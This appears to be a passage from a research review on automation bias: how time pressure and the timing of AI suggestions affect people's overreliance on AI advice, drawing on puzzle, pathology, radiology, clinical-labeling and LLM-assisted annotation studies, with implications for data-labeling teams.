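Group averages can hide large differences in how people respond to advice. In pilot studies for the puzzle experiments, many participants said they either ignored the assistant or relied on it heavily. Swaroop and colleagues therefore divided participants into two equal groups by overreliance rate. In Experiment 2, a participant's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, with or without a timer.

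Only people who overrelied less scored higher than both the assistant alone and the average unassisted person, and they did so even under time pressure. This held when the researchers sorted people by their overreliance in the first half of the shift and scored them on the second, except that one comparison narrowly missed significance. But people who reject bad suggestions may already be better at the puzzles. The unassisted group included both strong and weak solvers, so beating its average doesn't prove that the assistant helped the strong ones.

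Overreliers also tended to be faster, but the strength of this link is uncertain because Swaroop and colleagues report correlations of just −0.04 and −0.02, far too small to be significant in samples of this size. Speed alone would be a poor way to identify raters who copy the AI. None of the personality traits they tested reliably predicted overreliance either. Planted errors test for copying more directly than speed or personality questionnaires do.

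A fourth group, the mixed condition, was randomly given no help, AI-before or AI-after on each puzzle. In an exploratory analysis of this group's timed participants, AI-after raised overreliers' accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%, but on easy puzzles it slowed them down without improving their accuracy. People who overrelied less did well on hard puzzles with AI-before, which was also faster.

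A team could use this by asking for a first answer only when a rater tends to copy and the item looks hard. The evidence for this rule is thin, because the analysis covers probably about two dozen overreliers and each of the two percentages is based on roughly a hundred puzzles. The rule also requires knowing which items are hard before anyone labels them.

Without a timer, people accepted more bad AI-before suggestions in the mixed condition, where only some puzzles had AI-before suggestions, than when every puzzle had one. This difference was absent under time pressure, perhaps because overreliance was already high. Noti and Chen had reported a similar scarcity effect earlier. A team that withholds suggestions on some items to test its raters may therefore change how the raters treat the remaining suggestions.

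### Habits that outlast the timer

Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment used the same puzzles but gave a much less clear result. The 159 participants worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between shifts with and without the timers. Overreliance on AI-before was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Unassisted people scored almost the same in both conditions (0.58 and 0.59).

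People kept working fast after the timer was removed. Those who started without it were slow in their first shift, but in their next untimed shift they were much quicker and behaved as they had under pressure. Those who started with the timer never had an unhurried shift. The data from the untimed shifts therefore mixed unhurried work with work still affected by the timer.

Practice alone doesn't fit the results of the two experiments, although people do get faster at puzzles as they learn. Participants in both experiments worked for 20 minutes in total, so if practice were the only cause, those who never saw a timer should have sped up too. With AI-before, however, those people averaged 76 seconds per puzzle in Experiment 2, while people in the untimed shifts of Experiment 1 averaged 48. The averages for timed work were nearly the same, at 41 and 39 seconds. This comparison supports the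 habit explanation but doesn't prove it, because the experiments had different participants and a five-minute shift may itself feel hurried.

When habits formed under time pressure carry over to untimed items, comparing the same person's timed and untimed work makes the effect of pressure look too small. All of Haduong and Smith's workers went through the timed scheme, and two thirds of them had at least one untimed scheme after it. Van Rossum's participants also judged images both with and without pressure. Both studies may therefore underestimate the effect.

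A timer used during a busy week of labeling might therefore affect the work done after it. The sessions lasted about 40 minutes, so they can't show whether the habit lasts overnight. A team comparing time limits should assign each limit to different raters or start with the longest.

Untimed tests may also be a poor way to select raters for timed work. In Experiment 1, behaviour in a timed first shift predicted who would overrely on the AI later, but behaviour in an untimed first shift did not. The untimed result is based on only 41 people, so a weak relationship could have gone undetected.

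### Which errors extra time reveals

Rastogi and colleagues controlled time more tightly, by not letting workers move on until the time limit was up. Forty-seven online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a course, with the AI's prediction on the screen. Each worker did separate blocks with 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds per student, in random order.

The researchers planted eight errors among the 36 students by reversing predictions that the AI had got right. Workers accepted 52% of the planted errors when they had 10 seconds and 33% when they had 25. The trend is statistically significant but imprecise. The fitted drop in acceptance between 10 and 25 seconds could be anywhere from about 2 to 27 percentage points.

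Workers had learned the task from 15 practice students, so they could recognise many of the planted errors. The AI's own mistakes seem to have been harder to spot. Its reported accuracy implies that it was wrong on about 7 of the other 28 students. Workers rejected only about 10% of its predictions for those 28 under every time limit, so on average they could have caught at most about three of the seven. Planted errors may therefore make extra time look more useful than it is for catching the mistakes a model makes naturally. A labeling team that plants errors to monitor its raters faces the same problem.

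A second experiment set time limits according to the AI's confidence. Workers got 25 seconds when its confidence was low and 10 when it was high. Overall accuracy was about the same as when time was divided equally or at random. This is not surprising, because even in the earlier model, with ideal numbers, allocating time by reliability added less than two points. When workers also knew the AI's confidence level, they rejected more of its wrong low-confidence predictions.

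Older research on automated aids also suggests that people catch fewer errors when hurried. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes two such experiments. In one, by Tatasciore and Loft (2024), people chose uncrewed vehicles for missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice, and caught fewer of its errors with 12 seconds than with 25. In the other, by Rieger and Manzey (2022), people searched X-rays of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds. Time pressure hurt their performance both with and without an aid, and they agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. The aid didn't protect them from the effects of hurrying, but these results don't establish that hurrying made them agree with it more.

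In an experiment by Salatino and colleagues, 36 military cadets and officers had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether a drone should attack. The researchers report that the time limit had no effect on the decisions. This is weak evidence against overreliance under time pressure, because they measured how often participants chose to attack, not how often they agreed with the AI. Almost everyone also made the same choice in the morally simple scenarios, so there was little room for time pressure to change the results.

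Participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions under the shorter time limit, with the average rating falling from 73 to 71 on a scale from −100 to 100. They also felt less responsible when they had AI advice, with the average falling from 75 to 69. A rater who feels less responsible might check less, but the experiment did not test this.

### Help at the start of a longer task

The tasks so far took seconds or about a minute. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) randomised the time limit on a much longer task. Their 393 participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to read documents that differed in relevance, trustworthiness and point of view, then write an essay justifying a decision about a civic problem. According to Fu, in a University of Chicago article about the work, people in the pilot studies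 took about 20 minutes on average.

The researchers also randomised access to a chat model. Participants had it throughout, only in the first third of their time, only in the last third, or not at all. With 10 minutes, people who had the model from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone, but with 30 minutes they wrote worse ones.

The earlier model predicted this crossover, and the explanation looks similar. Extra time greatly improved the essays of people who began alone but did little for those who began with the AI. Fu reports that people who started with the AI added few arguments of their own when they had more time, and went back to the documents less often while writing. The AI's output seems to have replaced reading they would otherwise have done.

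The results for people with early access support this explanation. In the 30-minute version, they lost the model after 10 minutes and had 20 minutes to work without it. They gained little from those 20 minutes, even though the hurried group had only half as long in total. Taking the assistant away after it has shaped a person's view of the task may therefore not restore independent work.

Using essays rather than labels could exaggerate the reversal, because an essay's score depends on how many good arguments people draw from the documents. Someone who takes shortcuts in the reading loses points even if their decision is sound. A rater who takes the same shortcuts might still pick the right one of four answers. The result is more relevant to raters who write detailed critiques or weigh conflicting sources.

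Zhi and colleagues also asked people to assess their own critical thinking. These self-assessments were nearly the same across conditions, although the essays differed. Asking raters whether a time limit or an assistant has affected their work may therefore reveal very little.

### How far the results apply to labeling

The assistants in these experiments were unusually inaccurate. In the alien puzzles, 40% of the suggestions people saw were wrong or second-best, while 42% were wrong in the student predictions and 50% in the hotel reviews. Researchers need many errors to measure overreliance, but a developer would rarely deploy such an assistant. If only 5% of suggestions were bad, the rise in overreliance from 41% to 59% would add about one error per 100 items, compared with about seven in the puzzles.

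That calculation assumes that people treat good and bad assistants alike. Raters who almost never see errors may stop looking for them, which would raise overreliance with or without a timer. Van Rossum's results suggest that the effect of time pressure also depends on the quality of the advice, but not in a simple way, because pressure didn't increase reliance on the better AI adviser.

Pay also differs. Swaroop's participants received a flat fee, with a bonus only for the best performer in each condition, so most of them earned nothing extra by working faster. Raters paid per item are already under pressure to work quickly, so they start from a faster pace, and a timer may change their behaviour less than it changed the puzzle solvers'.

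The puzzles also showed all the necessary information on one screen, with a reason that people could verify in seconds. Checking a claim about a long document or a large program takes much more work, so a hurried rater has a stronger incentive to skip it. The direction of the AI-before result probably carries over to labeling with short suggestions, but its size may not.

The table compares the experiments by the form of pressure and by when people saw the advice.

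| Experiment | Task | Form of pressure | Moment of advice | Effect of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, Experiment 2 | Logic puzzles | Visible timer, 60 seconds recommended | With the puzzle | More bad suggestions accepted, score almost unchanged |
| Swaroop and colleagues, Experiment 2 | Logic puzzles | Visible timer, plus 20 seconds recommended for the second look | After a first answer | Small, uncertain rise in bad suggestions accepted |
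| Cao and colleagues | Spatial reasoning, counting | Less time to weigh the advice | After a first answer | Less advice followed |
| Cao and colleagues | Spatial reasoning, counting | Less time before the first answer | After a first answer | Depends on the task |
| Haduong and Smith | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Bonus only within 30 seconds | After a first answer | With written justifications, less right advice and more wrong advice adopted |
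| Rastogi and colleagues, first experiment | Predicting students' results | 10 seconds instead of 25 | With the question | More planted errors accepted |
| Tatasciore and Loft | Choosing uncrewed vehicles | 12 seconds instead of 25 | Before the decision | Fewer of the aid's errors caught |
| Salatino and colleagues | Drone attack decisions | 4 seconds instead of 15 | After reading the scenario, before deciding | No reported effect on decisions |
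| Zhi and colleagues | Essay based on documents | 10 minutes instead of 30 | Chat available from the start | Help improved essays at 10 minutes and worsened them at 30 |

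## Medical experts under time pressure

Most participants in the experiments so far were online workers doing unfamiliar tasks, so they may have accepted wrong suggestions partly because they lacked the skill to judge them. Doctors who read medical images have that skill and work under real time pressure. Researchers can check many of their judgements against a careful count or the votes of a panel. The AI assistant often suggests a value, which the doctor, like a rater, can accept, adjust or ignore.

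One such value is the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample. Counting every cell takes too long for routine work, so pathologists estimate the percentage by eye. Genetic tests need enough tumour DNA; direct DNA sequencing, for example, requires about 25% tumour cells. If a sample has only 15% but a pathologist judges it to be above that threshold, the test may miss a mutation and doctors may choose the wrong treatment.

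### Estimating tumour cells in ten seconds

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 experts each estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. All but three were pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. The AI was a real cell detector that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made large errors on many of the others.

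In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. According to *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, the researchers first calculated that people needed about seven seconds to think and enter a number. Pilot participants found this too short, so the researchers instead used the average time of the fastest participants. The image and the AI's display blurred after seven and a half seconds, but experts could still submit an answer after the countdown ended, so the countdown limited viewing time more strictly than thinking time.

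| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, working alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error, with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Switches to the wrong side of the 25% threshold | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error after such a switch | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

The AI reduced the average error by 1.8 percentage points without the countdown and by 3.1 with it. Time pressure added 1.7 points to the error of experts working alone, but only half a point when they had the AI. Swaroop's puzzle solvers showed the same pattern. In the pathology experiment, though, the difference between the AI's effect with and without the countdown could easily be chance (p = 0.46). The evidence that the AI improved the estimates is much stronger than the evidence that it reduced the harm from time pressure.

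The experts all worked alone first, so practice could account for some of the improvement. The researchers randomised whether experts began each round with or without the countdown. But each expert worked under both conditions, so hurried habits may have carried over into the untimed work, as they seemed to in the puzzle experiments.

### Helpful and harmful switches

To find cases where the AI changed an expert's conclusion, Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate fell above or below the 25% threshold. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold after choosing the other side when working alone. The switch corrected a wrong answer in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38.

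The AI could therefore reduce the average error while causing more harmful switches than helpful ones. Average error counts every percentage point equally, but a decision switches only when the estimate crosses the threshold. Moving an estimate from 70% to 60% when the truth is 55% reduces the error by ten points but doesn't change the decision about the test, while moving it from 24% to 26% can reverse the decision.

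The number of harmful switches was the same with and without the countdown, but 19 cases in each condition are too few to establish that time pressure had no effect. If time pressure had raised the true rate by half, the experiment would probably not have detected it. The increase in error size, from 19.4 to 27.8 points, is also uncertain. It is less than 1.5 times its standard error, even if all 38 cases are treated as independent, and Rosbach and colleagues used only descriptive statistics for this comparison.

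Some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists often disagree about tumour cell percentages, and one who looks at an image again after two weeks may well give a different number. If her estimate changes from 23% to 27%, it crosses the threshold, and the switch counts as following the AI if the AI's estimate is also above the threshold. The experiment had no group that estimated every image twice without AI, so it could not measure how often this happens.

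### What the 7% measures

The 38 harmful switches are about 7% of the 560 assisted estimates. This figure isn't directly comparable to the overreliance rates of 41% and 59% among Swaroop's puzzle solvers, because those rates are calculated only from cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong, while the 560 estimates also include images on which the AI was right and a harmful switch was impossible.

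As a hypothetical example, suppose the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for 6 of the 20 images, which gives 168 wrong suggestions across 28 experts. Suppose also that experts working alone had been right in 100 of these cases and had made the same mistake as the AI in the other 68, and that those 68 estimates stayed wrong.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful switches out of all estimates | 38/560 | 7% |
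| Harmful switches out of the chances to make one | 38/100 | 38% |
| Overreliance rate | (38 + 68)/168 | 63% |

All three percentages describe the same behaviour. The 38% comes closest to measuring how readily people give up right answers because of the AI. The 63% shows a developer what share of the AI's errors would remain in the labels, including those the experts would have made without the AI.

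The comparison of 38 harmful switches with 29 helpful ones has the same problem, because raw counts can't show whether experts distinguish good advice from bad. An expert can make a helpful switch only when she starts out wrong and the AI is right. If there were 60 such cases, experts accepted good advice 48% of the time and bad advice 38% of the time, even though there were more harmful switches.

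Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% is in line with the 6% to 11% that Goddard and colleagues found in a review covering other medical fields. That agreement is only weak evidence that doctors in different fields are equally easy to mislead, because the percentage also depends on how often each assistant was wrong.

### The pull of the AI's number

Because the experts gave percentages, researchers can also measure how far each one moved towards the AI. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

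Weight of advice = (final − initial)/(advice − initial)

Suppose a pathologist's initial estimate is 20%, the AI suggests 40% and her final estimate is 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20)/(40 − 20) = 0.5, because she moved halfway to the AI's estimate. A weight of 0 means she kept her own estimate, and 1 means she adopted the AI's. If the true share is 22%, this movement is a harmful switch because it took her across the threshold, but if the true share is 35%, it helped her.

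The weight is negative when someone moves away from the advice and undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate. Rosbach and colleagues therefore used a version that always lies between 0 and 1, dividing the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the advice. On this measure, reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, which was statistically significant. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report of the same experiment, reliance also seemed to rise within the harmful switches, from 0.58 to 0.65.

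However, this version ignores whether an estimate moves toward or away from the AI's. If the pathologist in the example had moved from 20% to 10%, away from the AI, her weight of advice would be −0.5, but the modified measure would give 0.25. The modified measure therefore counts random changes between the two rounds as reliance, and hurried estimates probably vary more.

A regression avoids this particular problem. Rosbach and colleagues predicted each final estimate from the expert's initial estimate and the AI's number. Without the countdown, the coefficients were 0.57 for the initial estimate and 0.41 for the AI's number. With the countdown, they were 0.50 and 0.48. Experts seemed to give their own judgement slightly more weight than the AI's in both conditions, but the gap nearly closed under time pressure. The researchers interpret this as stronger anchoring.

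The AI's coefficient could also rise under time pressure even if nobody relied on the AI more. Suppose an expert ignored the AI and judged each image afresh in the second round. Her second estimate would still be related to the AI's, because both depend on the true share of tumour cells. The less accurate her first estimate, the more the AI's estimate would help to predict her second one, and first estimates were less accurate under time pressure. This probably doesn't explain the whole coefficient, but measuring its share would require a group that worked alone in both rounds, which the study did not include.

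More experienced doctors relied less on the AI. The modified measure of reliance was 0.06 lower for each step up in experience, across four categories from under 5 years to over 15. Lower reliance could protect senior doctors from bad advice, but it could also make them ignore good advice.

### When the AI repeats an expert's mistake

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* analyses the same experiment, so it isn't independent evidence. It concerns confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A pathologist who overestimates the share of tumour cells may stop doubting herself when the AI overestimates it too.

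The researchers first compared the gap between each expert's initial estimate and the AI's number with the gap that remained after the expert saw that number. Among initial estimates that were wrong in the same direction as the AI, each additional point of initial gap went with 0.65 points of remaining gap without the countdown and 0.56 points with it. They concluded that time pressure weakened confirmation bias, contrary to their expectations.

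But this coefficient can't separate confirmation bias from ordinary reliance. An expert who always moves 40% of the way towards the AI's answer will have 60% of the distance left, so her coefficient will be 0.6 whether or not the AI agrees with her. The coefficient would fall from 0.65 to 0.56 if hurried experts moved 44% of the way instead of 35%. The apparent reduction in confirmation bias may therefore be the increase in reliance.

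The researchers were aware of this ambiguity and did a second analysis. The AI's number had a coefficient of 0.60 when it was within 15 points of the initial estimate and 0.43 when it was further away. Experts were also more confident when the AI was close (3.87 out of 5, against 3.24), although the estimates in both groups were wrong. This is better evidence of confirmation bias, but the researchers did not repeat the analysis separately for hurried and unhurried estimates.

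Even this result has a less worrying explanation. An experienced pathologist has good reason to distrust an AI estimate far from her own, since a large disagreement may mean the AI has misread the image. The two groups also differed in more than distance, because the researchers included close cases only if the AI and both of the expert's estimates were wrong in the same direction, and set no such condition for distant ones.

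### Showing the AI's finding before or after a diagnosis

The pathology experiment put two weeks between the expert's own judgement and the AI's, but Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested a procedure that a clinic could use every day. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs, with no time limit, and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each. Eleven saw the AI's findings with the X-ray (AI-before), while eight had to record their own findings before seeing the AI's (AI-after).

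When the AI flagged a finding, the AI-before group agreed with it 71% of the time and the AI-after group 65%. The difference came almost entirely from less serious findings. For critical findings, which needed immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%. Perhaps the radiologists looked for the dangerous problems themselves and used the AI mainly for the rest.

The groups took about the same time, averaging 189 seconds per X-ray with AI-before and 191 with AI-after, whereas Swaroop's hurried puzzle solvers took longer with AI-after. One reason for the difference is that the radiologists rarely changed their decisions after seeing the AI's. They changed 70 of their 10,560 initial decisions, which is about 5% of the decisions where they disagreed with the AI. However, individual speeds varied so much that the experiment could easily have missed an increase of half a minute with AI-after.

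By keeping their first answers, the radiologists avoided some of the AI's mistakes but also missed good corrections. The AI alone was 94% accurate and the AI-after group 90%, and the group's final answers differed from the AI's on 11% of findings. Each finding was either present or absent, so one side was right in every disagreement, and these figures imply that it was the AI about two thirds of the time. The reference standard was a majority vote among other radiologists, who often disagreed, so some of the supposed errors may have been reasonable readings.

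Showing raters the AI's advice after they give their own answer doesn't guarantee that they will weigh it carefully. Before paying for this extra step, a labeling team should check how often raters revise their answers and whether the revisions are right.

### Reading time and accuracy together

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 let doctors set their own pace and measured both time and accuracy. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, asked nine radiologists to look for bulging blood vessels in 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Every session included readings with and without AI, so practice was less likely to favour the AI than in the pathology experiment.

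With AI assistance, radiologists' average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds, and the share of aneurysms they found rose from 88% to 97%. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared stayed at 79%. AI thus let radiologists be more accurate in a given amount of time, and they used part of that benefit to work faster and part to find more aneurysms.

Those averages combine junior and senior readers, whom AI affected differently. The three least experienced radiologists found 69% of the aneurysms without AI and all of them with it, but they were also the most easily misled. When the AI marked a healthy vessel as an aneurysm, they were certain the vessel was healthy in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 when they read the same vessels without AI. The three most experienced radiologists were certain in 19 readings both with and without AI. Readers at every level of experience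 saved time with AI.

In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, six radiologists read liver scans, and the time AI saved depended on their instructions. AI reduced the median time from 38 to 30 seconds when they had to report every lesion, and from 18 to 17 seconds when they had to report only possible metastases from bowel cancer. With the narrower instructions, accuracy rose from 80.9% to 82.1%.

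AI can evidently speed up an exhaustive search, which complicates the explanation suggested by the summary experiment of Saunders and colleagues. Raters in that experiment had to find every flaw, and they used the model's help to find more but saved no time. The radiologists may have saved time because they could confirm a marked lesion at a glance, while the summary raters had to check each critique against the text and write up what they found.

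Three other small studies found clear time savings but less certain gains in accuracy. In *Development and evaluation of a deep incremental learning system*, four radiologists read mammograms 19.5% faster with AI assistance. Their accuracy rose from 77% to 80%, but that increase could be due to chance. The model alone scored 90%, so the radiologists can't have just copied it. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, six radiologists became faster and better at ranking cases by suspicion, but their yes-or-no decisions did not improve significantly.

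Time is easier to measure than accuracy, as *From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification* shows. Three surgeons each judged 50 X-rays, and all were about ten to twelve seconds faster with AI. One of them also got 44 right instead of 39, but even that improvement was not statistically significant. A finding of no significant change in accuracy therefore doesn't show that accuracy stayed the same.

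### Wrong suggestions in clinical notes

An assistant that saves time on average can also slow people down on some items. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) reports an experiment in which 18 people with at least two years of medical school marked each medical term in doctors' notes and matched it to one of more than 400,000 standard concepts. They worked at their own pace for an hourly wage.

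In the first stage, some participants saw a list of suggested labels whenever they marked a term. This cut the median time per label from six seconds to three. When the algorithm did not suggest the right label, participants with suggestions were about as accurate as those without. Those with suggestions had learned where the algorithm tended to fail, and searched for a better label themselves more than 80% of the time.

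For one group, the researchers also removed the right label from some lists where the algorithm would normally have offered it. In these cases, participants searched less often (73% of the time) and labeled only 53% of the terms correctly, compared with 76% in the other groups. Some chose a related but wrong label, and others decided that no suitable label existed. People seem most vulnerable to error when a usually reliable assistant fails on an item that looks easy.

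Teams that plant errors to test their raters can overestimate or underestimate how careful those raters are, depending on whether the planted errors resemble the mistakes raters have learned to expect. In Rastogi and colleagues' student prediction task, workers seemed to catch planted errors more easily than the AI's own. In the clinical notes, the artificial failures were harder to handle than the natural ones.

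In the second stage, the software filled in many of the labels before participants started. Participants took a median of five seconds when a label was right, compared with seven for people starting from scratch, but when it was wrong they took about five seconds longer than people starting from scratch. Si's fact-checkers had spent no extra time on wrong explanations, so the clinicians seem to have been better at noticing that something was wrong. Even so, the median participant accepted 17% of the wrong labels, and individual rates ranged from 8% to 58%. For example, ten people accepted a label for mental perseverance where the note described a persistent cough.

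The software also drew attention away from terms it had not marked. Participants with pre-filled labels marked 58% of these terms, against 74% for those without. The comparison group had only three people, but the change from the first stage also suggests this effect. The share of such terms marked fell by 12 percentage points among participants who received pre-filled labels and rose slightly among the others. In the exit survey, however, those with pre-filled labels said the help had made the remaining terms easier to mark.

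By these figures, a right suggestion saves about two seconds and a wrong one adds about five, so pre-filling saves time only if more than 71% of the labels are right. In the experiment, 85% were right, which implies an average saving of about one second per suggestion. Some participants saved more by accepting labels in under a second, but faster participants tended to make more errors.

A time limit based on the average item would give raters too little time for items with wrong suggestions. Those items take longer because raters have to notice the mistake, reject the label and search for another. The experiment did not test a time limit, but raters under one could save the most time by skipping these steps.

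## How long annotation takes with model suggestions

In much labeling work, a language model fills in a label and a person accepts, edits or rejects it at their own pace. Reported effects on time per item range from a 73% decrease to a 68% increase.

Without a suggestion, a rater reads the item, works out a label and enters it. With one, she reads the item and the suggestion, decides whether the suggestion is right, and corrects it if it isn't. Reading the item should take about as long either way, so it drops out of the comparison. Let w be the time she needs to work out and enter a label, q the time she needs to read and check a suggestion, and a the share of suggestions she accepts. If she starts again whenever she rejects one, suggestions save time on average when:

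a × w > q

If an annotator takes 20 seconds to work out and enter a label and 8 seconds to check a suggestion, suggestions save time when she accepts more than 40% of them. If she can label an item in 5 seconds, checking suggestions slows her down even when they are all right. In practice, correcting a partly right suggestion may be faster than replacing it.

The condition does not include accuracy. A rater who accepts every suggestion without reading it has a q near zero and an a of 100%, so she saves more time than anyone who checks. She can also save the time that a careful rater must spend reading the item.

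### A saving measured within the same people

*AnnoABSA* (Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-controlled saving, measured with a tool the researchers built for labeling opinions in reviews. For each opinion in a sentence, the annotator marks the thing being judged and the words that express the judgment, then picks a category and labels the opinion positive, negative or neutral. Eight students with experience of such tasks labeled 50 restaurant sentences with suggestions and another 50 without, on separate days. The researchers varied which session came first and which sentences had suggestions, so neither practice nor easier sentences should have favored the suggestions.

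Average time fell from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds per sentence, a saving of 30%. Only eight people took part, so the true average saving could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 50%. The annotators' speeds also became more alike, which could mean the slowest people saved the most.

Model suggestions suit this task because its labels take many steps to enter but can be checked at a glance. For example, "The pizza and the burger were delicious" contains two opinions with four parts each. An annotator working by hand has to mark phrases and use menus to enter the first opinion, but can then copy it and change only the thing being judged.

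The tool also gives the model the ten most similar sentences that people have already labeled. In a separate test without annotators, these examples produced better suggestions than ten random ones. The time saved might therefore grow over a long project, though an early mistake could reappear in later suggestions.

Hellwig and colleagues did not measure whether the labels were correct, so some of the saving may have come at the cost of accuracy.

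### Larger savings with weaker baselines

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts*, report that annotation with a model took 65% less time than fully manual work, about 24 hours compared with 69. Children and adults had told stories from sets of six pictures, and annotators had to judge which of 17 elements, such as a character's goal, each story contained. The model DeepSeek-R1 labeled all 414 stories in about three hours. People then checked the labels in about 21 hours, an average of three minutes per story.

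The 69 hours are an estimate, not a measured time. They match 414 stories at ten minutes each, the time the researchers give for a trained annotator. If annotators had averaged seven minutes per story, manual work would have taken 48 hours and the saving would be 50%. At five minutes, it would be 30%. Some saving is still likely, because manual work would have been faster overall only if it averaged less than three and a half minutes per story. The comparison also counts the model's three hours as working time. Counting only people's time, the estimated saving is 70%.

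The largest time saving, 73%, is relative to a measured baseline, but that baseline comes from an earlier study with a different sample. In *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection*, Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues (2025) first had three annotators choose the main propaganda technique in each of 355 tweets without help, which took 152 seconds per tweet. In the second study, annotators also saw phrases that a model had marked, each with a suggested technique, and took 41 seconds per tweet.

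Two of the three annotators had already taken part in the first study. At 152 seconds per tweet, each had spent about 15 hours on the task before seeing a suggestion. The researchers replaced the most experienced annotator to limit the effect of practice, but they acknowledge that it may explain part of the saving. If practice alone had halved the time to 76 seconds, the suggestions would have saved 46%. The mix of tweets also differed, because the first sample was random while the researchers balanced the second across the techniques the model had predicted.

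Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *RapidX annotator*, report a 36% time saving for labeling industrial X-ray images, which Hellwig and colleagues cite as a result for AI-assisted labeling. The software also enhances the images to make defects easier to see. That alone could speed up labeling, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of model suggestions.

### Studies with little or no saving

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, preregistered the prediction that suggestions would save time. They recruited 410 online workers to label 200 quotations from community conversations about health and vaccination in New York, and 200 from conversations about local issues in Boston. For each New York quotation, workers answered seven questions by ticking any themes that applied. Separate groups worked without help, with a list of suggested themes below the quotation,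 or with the suggested themes highlighted among the answers.

| Help with the New York quotations | Seconds per quotation |
|---|---|
| None | 54.3 |
| GPT-4's suggestions as a list | 78.0 |
| The same list, described as coming from AI | 78.8 |
| GPT-4's suggestions already highlighted | 66.2 |
| Llama's suggestions as a list | 91.1 |

Annotation was slower in every group that had model suggestions. On the Boston quotations, the average time rose from 72 to 84 seconds with GPT-4's list of suggestions. Workers still liked the suggestions and mostly felt more confident with them.

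After each quotation, the assisted groups also rated how helpful and accurate the suggestions were. Schroeder and colleagues note that this question may account for the extra time. Answering it could easily have offset a small saving, but probably not one as large as Hellwig's. A 30% saving would have brought the time down to 38 seconds, so the rating would have had to take 28 seconds in the highlighted version and 40 seconds with GPT-4's list, which is a long time for a question with three options. The rating may also have made workers study the suggestions more closely.

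Both groups answered the question, so it can't explain why workers with the list took 12 seconds longer than those with highlighted answers. Workers with the list have to read each theme and find it among the questions, while those with highlighted answers only have to leave them in place. The quicker version also produced the most copying. All five workers chose the same suggested theme 38% of the time when it was highlighted, compared with 8% when they worked without help.

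*SenseMate* (Overney, Saldías et al., 2024) found a clearer slowdown in a similar task. Its 180 beginners took 49 seconds longer per passage when they saw recommended themes with explanations. The recommendations came from smaller models trained on experts' labels, not from a large language model.

Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, tested model suggestions on a much slower task. Annotators linked each relevant word in a sentence to the kind of scene it calls to mind, then marked the participants. The word "buy", for example, calls to mind a commercial transaction with a buyer, a seller and goods. Five annotators did this by hand for Brazilian television news, then revised a model's annotations of other sentences.

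Average annotation time fell from 15.0 to 13.0 minutes per sentence with the model's help, but this small saving could easily be due to chance. It is smaller than its standard error across the 12 documents, and annotators were faster with the model's help on only five of them. The result also depends heavily on one long document. If every sentence counts equally, annotators were 2.3 minutes per sentence faster with the model's help, but almost one minute slower when that document is left out.

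Differences between annotators add further noise. Nobody annotated the same sentences twice, so each document's two times came from different people, and the manual averages ranged from under 3 to almost 27 minutes per sentence.

The annotators may have used some of the benefit to do more work, as did the raters who used model critiques to find more flaws in summaries. Belcavello's annotators produced 160 annotations per document with the model's help and 129 without it, but those made with help were slightly less complete, with 91% of the required participants marked instead of 96%.

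| Study | Source of the unassisted time | Time per item without help → with help |
|---|---|---|
| Hellwig and colleagues | Same people, order varied | 34.8 → 24.2 seconds |
| Sahitaj and colleagues | Earlier study, partly the same people | 152 → 41 seconds |
| Zhao and colleagues | Estimate | 10 → 3 minutes of human work |
| Belcavello and colleagues | Same people, always manual first | 15.0 → 13.0 minutes |
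| Schroeder and colleagues, New York | Separate group | 54 → 66 to 91 seconds |
| Schroeder and colleagues, Boston | Separate group | 72 → 84 seconds |

### Explaining the differences

The type of baseline explains part of the pattern. The baselines for the two largest savings were an estimate and a figure from an earlier study, while comparisons with a baseline from the same experiment range from a 30% saving to a slowdown. A saving measured against a weak baseline may still be real, though, and Hellwig's was measured carefully.

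The time it takes to enter a label explains the contrast between Hellwig's and Schroeder's results fairly well. Hellwig's annotators entered several parts for each opinion, while Schroeder's workers ticked themes, which takes a second each. Most of the Schroeder workers' time must have gone into reading and thinking, and a suggestion gave them more to read.

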